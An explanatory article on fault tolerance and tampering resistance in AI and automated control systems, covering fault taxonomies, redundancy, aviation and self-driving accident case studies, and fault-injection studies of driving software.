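# Fault tolerance and tampering resistance in AI control architectures

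## What is a control architecture, and what can go wrong inside it?

An AI control architecture is the chain of sensors, perception software, decision software and actuators through which a machine acts. Self-driving cars, aircraft autopilots and warehouse robots have one. So do software agents built on language models, though their "sensor" may be a web page and their "actuator" a command to another program. Fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep doing its job, or at least to do no harm, when one of its parts stops working properly. Tampering resistance is the same ability when someone has deliberately interfered with the part.

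The two subjects belong together because each program in the chain relies on the output of earlier ones. The software that decides when a car should brake works from a list of objects with positions and speeds, which other software has computed from sensor data. If the list is wrong, the decision software can produce a wrong command even if it has no defects. But many wrong values inside a computer are harmless, and much of the research in this field is about identifying the ones that aren't.

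### The control loop

A self-driving car is approaching a van that has broken down in its lane. The car's sensors collect raw data: cameras record images, radar measures reflected radio waves, and LiDAR measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, typically ten times a second. Perception software turns the data into objects, so that a cluster of laser points becomes a van 30 m ahead. The system combines this with what it had already worked out, including the car's own speed and position, to form the state estimate, its current best account of itself and its surroundings. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in physical machines, also includes in this stage's outputs how uncertain each estimate is and how old the underlying observations are. Decision software compares the distance to the van with the distance the car needs to stop,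 and orders braking. The actuators, here the brakes, turn the order into force. The car slows, the sensors take new readings, and the cycle starts again.

Real driving software divides the work more finely. Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, have separate modules for sensing, perception, prediction (of where other road users will go), planning and control. The modules exchange messages over a shared communication layer. According to *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems with Hypothesis Validation* (2026), these systems also select different sequences of planning steps for different situations, such as following a lane or crossing an intersection. A defect in code that the car seldom runs can therefore go undetected for a long time.

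Because the cycle repeats, each action changes what the sensors pick up next. This often helps, since the next good reading replaces a single bad one, but it can also make an error worse. Yang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot whose camera mount shifts after a knock, so the state estimate places an obstacle farther from the robot's path than it really is. The robot takes a route with too little clearance, and as it turns, the obstacle leaves the camera's view. The planner then has only the old, wrong position to work with.

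### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, though the words are often used interchangeably in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error. In the car, a drifting timing circuit in the LiDAR would be a fault, the wrong distance in the state estimate an error, and braking too late a failure.

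Whether a problem counts as a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A wrong distance reading from a LiDAR sensor is a failure of the sensor, which is supposed to deliver correct distances, but it is an external fault for the perception software that uses the reading. Avižienis and colleagues use this idea to explain how faults propagate. When an error inside a component reaches its output, the component fails, and its failure becomes a fault for whatever depends on it.

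The chain can break at several points. A fault may stay dormant, producing no error until a particular input or condition activates it. An error may have no further effect because the system overwrites the affected value or never uses it. A second source of the same information may also compensate for an error in the first, sometimes without anyone having planned it.

Fog shortens a LiDAR's range even when the sensor works as its maker intended, so under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, fog is not a fault. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards caused by such performance limits. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of problems in outward-facing sensors, uses "fault" for both malfunctions and performance limits, because both corrupt the sensor's output. This wider usage is more practical for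 tracing consequences, because the braking software receives the same wrong distance either way.

Propagation also makes faults hard to find. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) identifies it as an obstacle to debugging, since small failures early in the pipeline show up only later. The review also reports that failures are often concentrated in the planning module, though some of these may well be upstream errors that first become visible there.

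### Silent, late, wrong and inconsistent

A component can fail by no longer sending data. If a LiDAR's driver software crashes, for example, the data stops until someone or something restarts the software. This kind of failure is comparatively easy to deal with if the next component notices it, but it may not. Possenti and colleagues also published software that inserts faults into recorded drives. In it, a LiDAR that has failed this way delivers an empty set of points, while a failed camera keeps repeating its last good frame. Software that does not check for these faults could mistake the empty set of points for an empty road. The repeated frame looks sharp and normal, but the scene has since changed.

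A late value was correct when the sensor took it but may be out of date when the system uses it. The same software delays camera and LiDAR frames by 0.1 to 0.8 seconds, and radar frames by 0.25 to 2 seconds. A newly computed estimate may still rest on old data, so Yang and colleagues want the age of a value measured from the moment the sensor took the reading. Their example is a robot that checks that a corridor is clear and sets off just after a person has walked into it.

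A wrong but plausible value is more troublesome. Even the crudest check would catch a distance of minus 4 m, but 30 m in place of 20 m looks like any other reading. LiDAR sensors can acquire a constant bias of this sort, and vibration, heat and ageing can make a sensor's calibration drift. Possenti and colleagues single out slow drift as insidious because the system keeps running while its sensors' readings gradually diverge.

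The last kind is the Byzantine fault, in which a component gives different information to different recipients. The name comes from an allegory in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals around a besieged city must agree on a plan by messenger while traitors among them tell one colleague to attack and another to retreat. In the car, a faulty unit might report the van at 30 m to the planner and at 20 m to a safety monitor. This can happen without malice, for example when a weak electrical signal falls halfway between a one and a zero and two receivers interpret it differently. Such faults are hard to handle because a recipient can't detect the discrepancy from its own copy alone.

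### A braking car with one bad sensor

A plausible but wrong sensor reading can cause a collision. Suppose a car is moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can brake at 7 m/s². Its stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, 20² / (2 × 7), or 28.6 m. The decision software orders full braking when the measured distance to an obstacle falls to 30 m. If the sensor is accurate and the brakes act without delay, the car stops 1.4 m short of the obstacle. If the sensor overstates the distance by 2 m, the car starts braking only 28 m away and hits the obstacle.

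Now suppose the sensor reads 10 m too far. When the measured distance reaches 30 m, the true distance is 20 m, and the car cannot stop in time. It hits the van at √(20² − 2 × 7 × 20) ≈ 11 m/s, or 39 km/h. Perception, state estimation, decision and brakes all worked correctly on the number they received.

The outcome changes a good deal with the details:

| Condition | True distance when braking starts | Result |
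|---|---|---|
| No fault, 20 m/s | 30 m | stops 1.4 m short |
| Reads 10 m too far, 20 m/s | 20 m | hits at 11 m/s |
| Reads 10 m too near, 20 m/s | 40 m | stops 11.4 m short |
| Reading 0.1 s late, 20 m/s | 28 m | hits at 2.8 m/s |
| Reading 0.8 s late, 20 m/s | 14 m | hits at 14.3 m/s |
| Reads 10 m too far, 10 m/s | 20 m | stops 12.9 m short |

A delay of 0.8 seconds does more damage here than a 10 m bias, even though every late reading was correct when it was taken. At 10 m/s, the bias causes no collision. The fault and the error are the same, but they no longer have a system-level effect, meaning a change in what the whole machine does. The size of an error inside a component is therefore a poor measure of danger unless one also knows the speed, the scene and the design margin.

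Incorrect information can make an action unethical as well as unsafe. For example, a car with a rule never to swerve towards a person may still swerve towards a cyclist if its state estimate puts the cyclist in the wrong lane. The car then breaks the rule, even though the rule is sound and the software applied it correctly.

### Accident and tampering

The faults described so far could all happen by accident. Tampering introduces the same kinds of fault on purpose, in a sensor, a message, the software, a model's weights or its rules. In *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, Schneier (2001) illustrates the difference with two imaginary computers. "Murphy's computer" suffers random errors and mistakes. "Satan's computer", a phrase from Anderson and Roger Needham, contains an intelligent adversary who tries to make things fail in the worst possible way at the worst possible time.

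Timing matters because a fault is harmless most of the time. In the braking example, a 10 m bias causes a collision only above about 17 m/s and only with an obstacle ahead. An accidental bias is always present, so a mechanic may find it before both conditions hold. An attacker can introduce the bias for just the two seconds when the car is approaching a stationary van on a fast road.

An attacker also chooses which part of the system to attack. Avižienis and colleagues point out that an external fault usually needs a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that lets it do harm. They compare an intrusion to radiation getting through a gap in a computer's shielding. Unlike radiation, an attacker searches for the gap, and has the most to gain from compromising a component whose output the rest of the system accepts without checking.

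Some errors occur only when several components fail together. *SoK* (2025), an analysis of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles whose title stands for "systematization of knowledge", maps how errors in one component lead to errors in the next. For example, a car that combines camera and LiDAR may overlook an obstacle only if both sensors miss it. If each sensor independently misses it once in 10,000 occasions, both miss it once in 100 million. But that figure is worthless as an estimate of the risk if an attacker can blind both sensors at the same moment, because the failures are then no longer independent.

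An attack can still fail, because the attacker needs access and the false value has to persist through the rest of the chain. In the *SoK* map, some steps are possible only in certain scenes, and a planning error leads to a physical impact only if it changes the car's motion and no later control or safety override cancels it. Tampering has to get past the same obstacles as an accidental error, but an attacker may have studied them beforehand.

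### Redundancy, and what to do after a fault

Redundancy gives a system more than one way to do the same job, such as a second sensor, so that the job still gets done if one fails. When there are several outputs, the system needs a voter, a component that compares them and selects or computes the one to use.

Redundancy protects a system only to the extent that its parts fail independently. A common-cause failure is the failure of several redundant parts from one shared cause. Two identical computers guard well against a chip that burns out, but if both run the same faulty program, both will give the same wrong answer. For that case, Avižienis and colleagues prescribe design diversity, which means separate designs for the same function. Yang and colleagues note that different hardware is not enough if the channels share a power supply, clock, calibration or processing step. In their example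 of the robot with the shifted camera, a collision monitor that uses the same state estimate as the planner may approve the same bad route. A separate proximity sensor could catch the mistake if it covers the right area and responds while the robot still has room to stop.

Once a system has detected a fault, it can stop safely or carry on safely. Engineers call the first fail-safe and the second fail-operational, but Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found conflicting definitions across the literature and proposed stricter ones. They define a safe state as one in which a system poses no unreasonable risk, and they classify a system by how it responds to a given combination of faults. It is fail-unsafe if it doesn't stay in a safe state, and fail-safe if it stays in a safe state but no longer does its job. If it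 stays in a safe state and still does its job, it is fail-operational when it performs at least as well as its specification requires of a fault-free system, and fail-degraded when it performs below that level.

Each label applies to particular faults and to a particular level of the machine. Stolte and colleagues describe electronic steering with two motors, one of which switches itself off after a fault. That motor is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor can supply all the required force, and fail-degraded if it supplies less but still enough to drive safely. A single combination of faults that the designers did not cover invalidates a label for the entire system. The braking car, for example, could have an excellent emergency stop for a sensor that stops sending readings and still be fail-unsafe for a sensor that reads 10 m too far, because nothing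 triggers the stop in time.

Stopping may itself be unsafe. In the standards for automated driving, a "minimal risk condition" is the state a car puts itself in when it cannot finish a trip, for example by pulling over. Stolte and colleagues observe that this condition can still exceed the acceptable risk, depending partly on how other road users react. One example is a car that halts in the fast lane of a motorway. An aircraft in flight cannot stop at all, so its essential controls have to keep working after a fault.

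## How have faulty sensors and computers led to dangerous commands in aircraft and cars?

Airliners carry spare sensors and computers, but bad data still reached the flight controls in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 and on a Qantas flight in 2008. A computer fault is the leading suspected cause of a JetBlue incident in October 2025. In a fatal 2018 collision involving an Uber test car, by contrast, the sensors worked but the perception software went wrong.

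The three aircraft systems ran conventional software, in which engineers write each rule by hand, and contained no AI. The cases are still relevant to AI because a learned controller depends on its inputs in the same way, and a more capable controller is no safer if it has nothing to check a false input against. Faults in a learned controller can be harder to diagnose and fix, however. Investigators of the Qantas accident could identify the exact rule that let the false value through, and Airbus could rewrite it, but a neural network seldom has a single rule that anyone could find and change.

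### Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor and a repeated command

The angle of attack is the angle between the oncoming air and a reference line on the aircraft or its wing. If it grows too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. The 737 MAX was an older design with larger engines, which Boeing had to mount further forward and higher to keep them clear of the ground. At a high angle of attack, their thrust tended to raise the nose further. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a program in the flight control computer. When the angle of attack was high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

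Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off. The crashes killed all 346 people on board. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, traces both crashes to the same sequence. Every MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights, the sensor it was using gave a falsely high angle, and MCAS pushed the nose down as designed.

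The pilots could counter this with the trim switches on their control columns, which move the same stabiliser. But the sensor still gave a high angle, so MCAS pushed the nose down again a few seconds after they released the switches. One faulty sensor could therefore trigger repeated commands, whose effects added up unless the crew fully reversed each movement. A panel of aviation authorities that reviewed the design noted that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the hinged surface that pilots move by pulling on the column.

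The obvious safeguard was to compare the two sensors and switch MCAS off whenever they disagreed, even without knowing which one was wrong. This would have had little downside, since Boeing had told the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that MCAS operated only far outside normal flight. A limit on repeated activation would also have helped. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing staff raised concerns about the reliance on one sensor in 2015, and about the effect of false data and repeated activation in 2016. Colleagues dismissed some of these concerns and did not investigate others thoroughly. Nobody passed them to the FAA because no rule required it. The project's chief engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it used one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

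The MAX was also supposed to have an "AOA Disagree" alert, a cockpit message for when the two angle-of-attack sensors differ. It did not work on most of the fleet because the software enabled it only on planes with an optional cockpit gauge, which most airlines had not bought. A working alert would not have stopped MCAS, but it might have helped a crew identify the problem or prompted mechanics to look at the sensor before the next flight. Boeing had also considered and rejected an MCAS warning light. Its absence probably mattered less, because the light would have come on when MCAS failed to activate, and in both crashes MCAS activated when it should not have.

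That left the pilots as the last defence, and Boeing had evidence that they might not respond in time. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not share this with the FAA, the airlines or their pilots. In March 2016 it also got the FAA's approval to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, hours after Boeing managers had approved a redesign of the system. Indonesia's investigators concluded that a crew who had never heard of MCAS might mistake it for the speed trim system, an older function that moves the stabiliser more slowly.

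Boeing rejects part of this account, and told the committee in September 2020 that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA, by name and as a new system. The committee's staff accept that the FAA knew of MCAS, but cite minutes from 2013 in which Boeing employees planned to describe it externally as an addition to speed trim, so as to avoid "greater certification and training impact". This dispute is about Boeing's candour and doesn't affect the technical sequence, for which the evidence is solid.

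### Qantas 72: three units, one of them faulty

Qantas flight 72 shows that using more sensors, the easy remedy suggested by the MAX crashes, may not be enough. On 7 October 2008, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. Its three air data inertial reference units measured airspeed, angle of attack and the aircraft's attitude and motion, and sent the results to the flight control computers. At 04:40:26 UTC, unit 1 began to send intermittent false values, or spikes, for all of its measurements. The other two units worked normally throughout.

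The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated for three years. Its report, *In-flight upset* (2011), attributes many of the spikes to a labelling error, in which the unit's processor attached the value of one measurement to the label of another. The flight computers could then receive, for example, an unrelated number labelled "angle of attack". The unit flagged its inertial data as invalid but sent the false air data, including the angle of attack, as valid.

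The flight computers compared the angles of attack from three sensors. While all three were valid and consistent, the computers used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and used sensor 3 only for comparison. If sensor 1 or 2 deviated significantly from the other two, the computers ignored new readings for 1.2 seconds and used a remembered value. This was a sensible way to handle a brief glitch, which would normally end within that time. But the computers then went back to the average, and if another spike was present at that moment, they included it in the calculation.

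The following invented figures, for an aircraft flying at a true angle of 2°, show the effect:

| Time since first spike | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Angle the computers use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spike | 2° | 2° | 2° | 2°, the average of 1 and 2 |
| 0 s | 50° | 2° | 2° | 2°, remembered |
| 0.5 s | 2° | 2° | 2° | 2°, remembered |
| 1.2 s | 50° | 2° | 2° | 26°, the average of 1 and 2 |

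An angle of 26° would mean that the aircraft had stalled or was close to stalling. The right response to a stall is to lower the nose, and the computers did so at 04:42:27. The command lasted less than two seconds, but the aircraft reached 8.4° nose-down, descended 650 feet and threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. A weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. At least 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts unfastened. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed safely.

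The error could have been stopped earlier, either in the unit itself or in the flight computers. The unit had built-in tests, but none of them could detect this kind of fault in the air data. The flight computers had two correct readings available at every moment, and a voter that took the middle of the three values would have used 2° throughout. The unit had also declared its own inertial data invalid, which was a reason to distrust everything else it sent, but nobody had planned to use that information. Eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews to switch off both the air data and the inertial part of a unit after an inertial fault warning. The crew of flight 72 had no such procedure, and they had only about two minutes to respond while receiving a stream of mostly spurious warnings.

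Airbus then changed the software. According to a safety notice from the ATSB (2011), the new version still averages sensors 1 and 2 but no longer has the 1.2-second memory. It monitors the three values for consistency and each one for oscillation. If it finds a problem, it rejects the affected unit's air data for the rest of the flight, even if the fault comes and goes.

The flaw was known to have affected the flight path only once in over 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft, and the reference units had produced such spikes only three times in 128 million hours of operation. The ATSB classed the event as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic", and the flaw was within the probability that the certification rules allowed at that level. The original design was arguably good enough, but the rarity was partly luck, because nobody had identified the flaw and judged it tolerable. Peer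 reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests in 1991 and 1992 had all missed it because the engineers had not fully considered what frequent spikes from one unit would do.

The original trigger remains unknown. The investigators found that a software bug, a hardware fault, temperature, vibration and radio interference were all unlikely causes. They could neither confirm nor rule out that a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip in the unit.

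### JetBlue 1230: an open investigation

The same cause was suspected seventeen years later, after JetBlue flight 1230 pitched down on 30 October 2025. The Airbus A320 was cruising from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from France's air accident bureau, the BEA, reports that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it.

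The notice adds that the event probably happened during a switchover between the A320's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move the surfaces that control pitch and roll. It does not establish whether a faulty command caused the switchover or the switchover itself disturbed the controls. The BEA was passing on preliminary information from the American authorities, so its notice is not independent evidence. JetBlue's maintenance report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, identifies ELAC 2 as the cause based on flight recorder data, and mechanics replaced the computer.

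On 28 November, Airbus (2025) said its analysis of the event showed that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data the flight controls need. A particle passing through a chip can change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse, which engineers call a single-event upset. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, according to Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025). European and American regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected ELACs before the next flight. For most aircraft, this meant going back from software version L104 to its predecessor, L103+.

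Airbus's announcement described what intense radiation could do, though many readers took it to mean that a solar storm had caused the JetBlue incident. Ryden and Dyer (2025), in *Expert comment*, called the reference to intense radiation "somewhat puzzling" because levels on the day of the incident were normal for that altitude. The large increase came on 11 November, when radiation at cruising height briefly reached almost ten times its usual level. An ordinary cosmic ray from outside the solar system could still have caused the incident, since these rays arrive all the time and can also flip a bit.

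The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which leads the investigation (ENG26LA004), has established much less. Its text, which the independent archive NTSB Reports (2025) reproduces, describes the flight and the injuries, then reports that a preliminary assessment by Airbus identified a concern with the ELAC's software design as a "possible contributing factor". It does not mention radiation. The NTSB has published no later finding, and in August 2026 its text still described the investigation as ongoing. The latest official wording, in *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) from the European regulator EASA, also calls a malfunction of the affected ELAC a "possible contributing factor". The directive states that, at worst, the condition could cause an elevator movement strong enough to exceed the aircraft's structural limits.

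A software change can keep a bit flipped by radiation from reaching the controls, though it can't prevent the flip. Dewi Daniels, who wrote software for the Airbus A380's landing gear, describes such protection in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026). The landing gear program kept three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its bits inverted, so it could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from another. Daniels guesses that L104 introduced a function that lacked this sort of protection and that the other computers did not cross-check.

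If the guess is right, the designers could have stopped the error by having the computers check each other or by keeping a second copy of one number. Nobody outside the investigation can currently identify the first wrong value, and possibly nobody inside it can either. It is clearer that the autopilot limited the harm by staying on and bringing the aircraft back within seconds.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

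On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h) and killed her. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car, which had radar, LiDAR and a camera, detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The sensor readings were correct, and the first error was the label the system gave her.

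Fortune (2019) reported from the investigation that the system first classified Herzberg as a vehicle, then switched several times between vehicle, bicycle and an unspecified "other". It never classified her as a pedestrian. The designers had made no provision for jaywalkers. According to an NTSB document quoted by NBC Boston, the software could not classify an object as a pedestrian unless the object was near a crosswalk.

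The wrong labels were dangerous because they also affected the software's prediction of where the object was going. The software based this prediction partly on the goal it assigned to each type of object, and it assigned none to objects in the "other" category. It also used the object's earlier positions, but ignored them whenever the classification changed. A person walking at 1.4 m/s moves 2.8 m in two seconds, enough to show that she is crossing the road. The software lost this evidence with each change of label, so it could treat a woman moving steadily towards the car's lane as a new, stationary object that did not require braking.

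The system identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to WLRN (2019). By then the car could no longer avoid her, but it could have slowed down. Uber's engineers had added a feature called "action suppression" to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms, and IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes how it delayed any planned braking for one second. By a rough calculation, a car travelling at 40 mph that starts braking at 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds away hits at about 10 mph, but if it starts one second later, it hits at about 37 mph. Real brakes take a moment to act, so the true difference would be smaller, but it could still matter a great deal to a pedestrian.

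The remaining defence was the operator behind the wheel. She was looking down towards her phone until about one second before the impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each test car to one.

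The software could have stopped the error earlier in several ways. It could have kept an object's previous positions when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians anywhere on the road, or slowed the car when the label kept changing, since this was a sign that the classification was unreliable. Uber later revised the software and told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is the company's own estimate, but it is plausible, because a car at 40 mph travels about 70 m in four seconds and this one needed less than 25 m to stop.

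Tempe is the closest of the four cases to present-day AI, because developers usually use machine learning to recognise objects. But the steps that turned a wrong label into a collision were ordinary design decisions: discarding the positions, leaving out jaywalkers and delaying the brakes.

### How the four cases compare

In three of the cases, the machine already had the information it needed, and the accident had more to do with how the software used that information than with the number of sensors. The MAX had a second sensor, but MCAS didn't use it. Two of the A330's three units were healthy, but its computers started using the rejected unit's data again after 1.2 seconds. The Uber car had several seconds of position data, but its software discarded it. Whether JetBlue 1230 belongs with these cases depends on what the NTSB finds.

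As with the braking car, the outcome depended less on the size of the error than on the time and space left to recover. The false angle on the Qantas flight may have been as extreme as anything the MAX sensors produced, but the command ended within two seconds and the aircraft had 37,000 feet to recover. The MAX crews were still climbing after take-off when MCAS began repeatedly pushing the nose down. The Uber car had about 20 m left when its software identified the danger.

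People were a poor last defence in all four cases, for different reasons. The MAX pilots did not know what they were trying to counteract. On the Qantas flight, the harm was done before anyone could have reacted, and on the JetBlue flight, the autopilot recovered the aircraft. The Tempe operator had the simplest task, watching the road and braking, but she had little practice at it because the car drove itself most of the time.

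## Which accidental faults inside AI driving software reach the controls?

Most accidental faults inside driving software never change how the car drives. Engineers know this mainly from fault injection, in which they introduce faults into a system, usually in a simulator, and record the effects. Accidents are a poorer guide because they reveal only the faults that reached the controls, and even then the original cause may be untraceable, as on Qantas flight 72. The experiments suggest that the errors most likely to reach the controls are those that occur late in the processing chain and lasting errors in data that the software has no second source for.

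### One flipped bit

Heat or a low supply voltage can flip a stored bit, just as radiation can. The effect depends on which bit it is.

Many programs store distances and neural network weights in a 32-bit format that resembles scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, eight hold an exponent and 23 hold a fraction. For ordinary numbers, the value is

(−1)^sign × (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

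The braking car's threshold of 30 m is 1.875 × 2⁴, so the stored fraction is 0.875 and the stored exponent is 131, or 10000011 in binary. A single flip can turn it into any of these:

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 30.000002 m |
| Highest fraction bit | 22 m |
| Lowest exponent bit | 15 m |
| Third-lowest exponent bit | 480 m |
| Highest exponent bit | almost exactly 0 m |
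| Sign bit | −30 m |

An error of two thousandths of a millimetre disappears when the software rounds the distance to the nearest centimetre. But if an error changes the measured distance to an obstacle from 30 m to 480 m, the obstacle appears too far away to require braking. Flipping an exponent bit can cause even larger changes in a neural network's weights, the learned numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. Most weights are small, and flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

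### Wrong results without an alarm

Hardware catches many bit flips. Memory often has an error-correcting code, which uses extra bits to repair a single flip and detect a double one. Other faults crash the program, and a supervising program can detect the crash. In silent data corruption, the hardware produces a wrong result without any sign of an error.

In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), Tung, Huang and colleagues simulated permanent defects in a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large neural networks. About 25,000 simulations ended in silent corruption and 28,000 in a hang or a detected error, so nearly half of the defects that had an effect went undetected. Only 1% of the wrong values were infinities or "not a number", which software can easily check for. About half were zeros, and the rest looked like ordinary numbers.

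These results cast doubt on a common fault model, in which experimenters simulate a fault by flipping one random bit. Excluding the zeros, fewer than 40% of the corrupted values had a single flipped bit, and exponent bits flipped least often. Experiments that use this model may therefore include too many exponent flips and too few multi-bit errors. But Tung and colleagues studied permanent defects in one chip design, and the proportions could differ for faults caused by radiation or for faults in a car's computer.

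### How errors die out or persist

In 2022, researchers led from the University of Rochester traced errors through the driving system Autoware. Gan, Whatmough and colleagues (2022), in *BRAUM*, made 14,196 injections into 23 of its programs over 30 days, while it drove in the CARLA simulator. They flipped random bits in the processor, and also altered the programs' outputs to imitate attacks and software bugs, so the results do not describe bit flips alone. They then measured how often an error changed the commands to the actuators:

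| Program containing the error | Errors that changed the commands |
|---|---|
| LiDAR preprocessing | 0% |
| Object detection, tracking and prediction | 0% |
| Matching LiDAR data to a map to find the car's position | 23.4% |
| Speed setting | 36.3% |
| Smoothing filter for the commands | 69.2% |
| Gate for the final commands | 80.6% |
| Decision maker | 100% |

Perception errors disappeared because Autoware had other data to compare them with. It discarded camera detections that matched no LiDAR detection, then combined the remaining objects with the raw LiDAR points. An object missing from the detections could therefore still appear on the planner's map. Other errors had no effect because the software never read the wrong value. For example, errors in signals that matter only when the car is moving made no difference while it was waiting to set off.

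Some errors also fade over time. A tracker that combines many frames gives little weight to a single bad one, and a planner that starts afresh ten times a second soon replaces a bad plan. Autoware's smoothing filter weakens sudden jumps in the commands, but about 60% of errors of up to 10% still got through, as did all of the largest ones.

Memory can preserve an error as well as dilute it. Autoware updates the car's position by adding the distance travelled (speed times elapsed time) to the previous position. If the speed is wrong by 10 m/s for one cycle of 0.1 s, the position shifts by only 1 m, but that error carries over into later positions until the software corrects it against a map. If the speed stays wrong for two seconds, the error grows to 20 m. A false entry in a stored map or in a pedestrian's track can also affect one plan after another. A flipped bit in a neural network's weights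 affects every frame until the software reloads the weights.

The 0% for perception is specific to Autoware and to these errors. Gan and colleagues altered at most 80 points in LiDAR clouds of roughly 900 to 4,000, so plenty of correct points remained to reveal an obstacle. They also treated an output as corrupted only if it fell far outside its normal range, and counted smaller deviations as masked. Mislabeling an object was harmless in their tests, but it contributed to the fatal Uber collision in Tempe. A changed command, however, is not necessarily dangerous, because the next one will often correct the car's course.

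### From hardware faults to collisions

Jha, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems*, counted accidents rather than changed commands. In CARLA, a neural network drove a car through three risky scenes, in which the car ahead braked hard, another car cut in, or two cars collided in front. The researchers injected either a one-off fault, which corrupted the result of a single instruction, or a permanent one, which corrupted every result of one type of instruction. They did this both in the GPU and in the general-purpose processor (CPU):

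| Fault | Runs with an active fault | Software crashed or hung | Accident | Car over 2 m off its normal path, no accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU, one-off | 1,500 | 125 | 2 | 4 |
| GPU, permanent | 1,539 | 247 | 17 | 14 |
| CPU, one-off | 1,068 | 440 | 0 | 0 |
| CPU, permanent | 1,179 | 860 | 0 | 0 |

CPU faults often stopped the software, which the system can detect, but they never caused an accident. This is probably because the GPU did most of the driving calculations in this system, while the CPU mainly loaded and set up the program. The results could be quite different in a car whose planner runs on the CPU.

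Of the 17 accidents with permanent faults, 14 happened in the cut-in scene and none in the scene where two cars collided ahead. The set-up may also have reduced the harm from one-off faults, because two copies of the driving program took turns processing the sensor data and such a fault affected only one copy.

Recent work on real hardware supports the finding that late errors do more damage. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) used a language model to write fault tests for driving software running on an embedded computer, with a simulated road. They compared the results with those from tests engineers had prepared by hand. In both sets, bit flips in the control program reduced the success rate most, and flips in perception reduced it least. This makes sense, since little remains after the control program to filter out an error.

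The manoeuvre also mattered a great deal. When the software lost 10% of its camera frames in the hand-prepared tests, the car completed 94% of its runs behind another vehicle but only 55% of its overtaking runs. In the generated tests, the figures were 92% and 62%. A developer who tested only car-following could easily conclude that losing frames has little effect.

### Faults in the sensors

Sensor faults occur at the start of the chain but can still reach the controls, because they may corrupt the data that later stages would use to correct a mistake. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) injected 16 kinds of camera fault and eight kinds of LiDAR fault into Baidu's Apollo. They tested each kind in 100 simulated scenarios, using a search program called FADE to adjust the fault's settings to provoke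 unsafe behaviour. They repeated the experiment ten times and attributed a safety violation to the fault only if the car drove safely without the fault.

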